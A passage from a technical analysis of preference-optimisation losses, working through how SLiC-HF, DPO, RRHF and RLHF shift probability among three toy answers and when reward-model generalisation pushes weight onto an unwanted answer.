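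In the example with "No" and "Never", SLiC-HF's hinge loss starts at 1 and reaches zero when "No" has a probability of 0.07, "Never" 0.03 and "Yes" 0.90. This cut-off limits displacement, whereas DPO would continue until "Yes" had nearly all the probability if "No" won every comparison. But with a margin of 1, the cut-off comes too late to prevent the harm. It is more useful when "No" starts out at least 2.7 times as probable as "Never", because SLiC-HF then does not train on the pair. DPO still does, because it measures its margin from the reference policy and so always starts with a margin of zero.

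The supervised term counteracts the hinge term. If the target text is "No" and $\lambda = 1$, the full loss is lowest when the three probabilities are 0.39, 0.28 and 0.32. "No" loses only a little probability, but its log-probability lead over "Never" is about a third of the margin. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.28, the hinge term outweighs the supervised term until the lead reaches the margin, so the supervised term doesn't change where training ends. SLiC-HF's protection therefore depends on $\lambda$ and on the target, which may be a human-written text unlike either response in the pair.

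RRHF's ranking term stops even earlier. Its margin is zero, so it would not change the model at all in this example, where the two tokens start equally probable. For longer responses, its gradient divides each log-probability's contribution by the response's length, so the main theorem doesn't apply to it. The term can still lower both probabilities while it is active, but the supervised loss on the best response counteracts this.

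### How much of this applies to RLHF

RLHF is also sensitive to pair counts if its reward family excludes the true reward, because the same formula describes how the reward model fits the comparisons. A poor reference policy also gives RLHF a bad order. If the reward model is accurate and only the policy is too small, the sensitivity disappears, because the RL stage does not depend on which pairs the labellers saw.

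A reward model can also generalise from "No" and "Never" in the same harmful way. Suppose it computes rewards as a linear function of fixed representations, and the three answers have positions 2, 3 and −2 as before. Training it until "No" scores 1 above "Never" can give rewards of −2, −3 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the RLHF optimum for these rewards gives the answers probabilities of 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90, the same as SLiC did. Sampling doesn't help in this case, because the reward model gives the highest reward to the wrong answer.

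Sampling helps when the reward model has learned from other data that "Yes" is bad. If the rewards for "No", "Never" and "Yes" are 2, 1 and −2, "No" still leads "Never" by 1, but the RLHF optimum gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.003. A direct loss on the stored pair does not account for "Yes", so the probability the model gives it depends on the other training pairs and any supervised or KL term.
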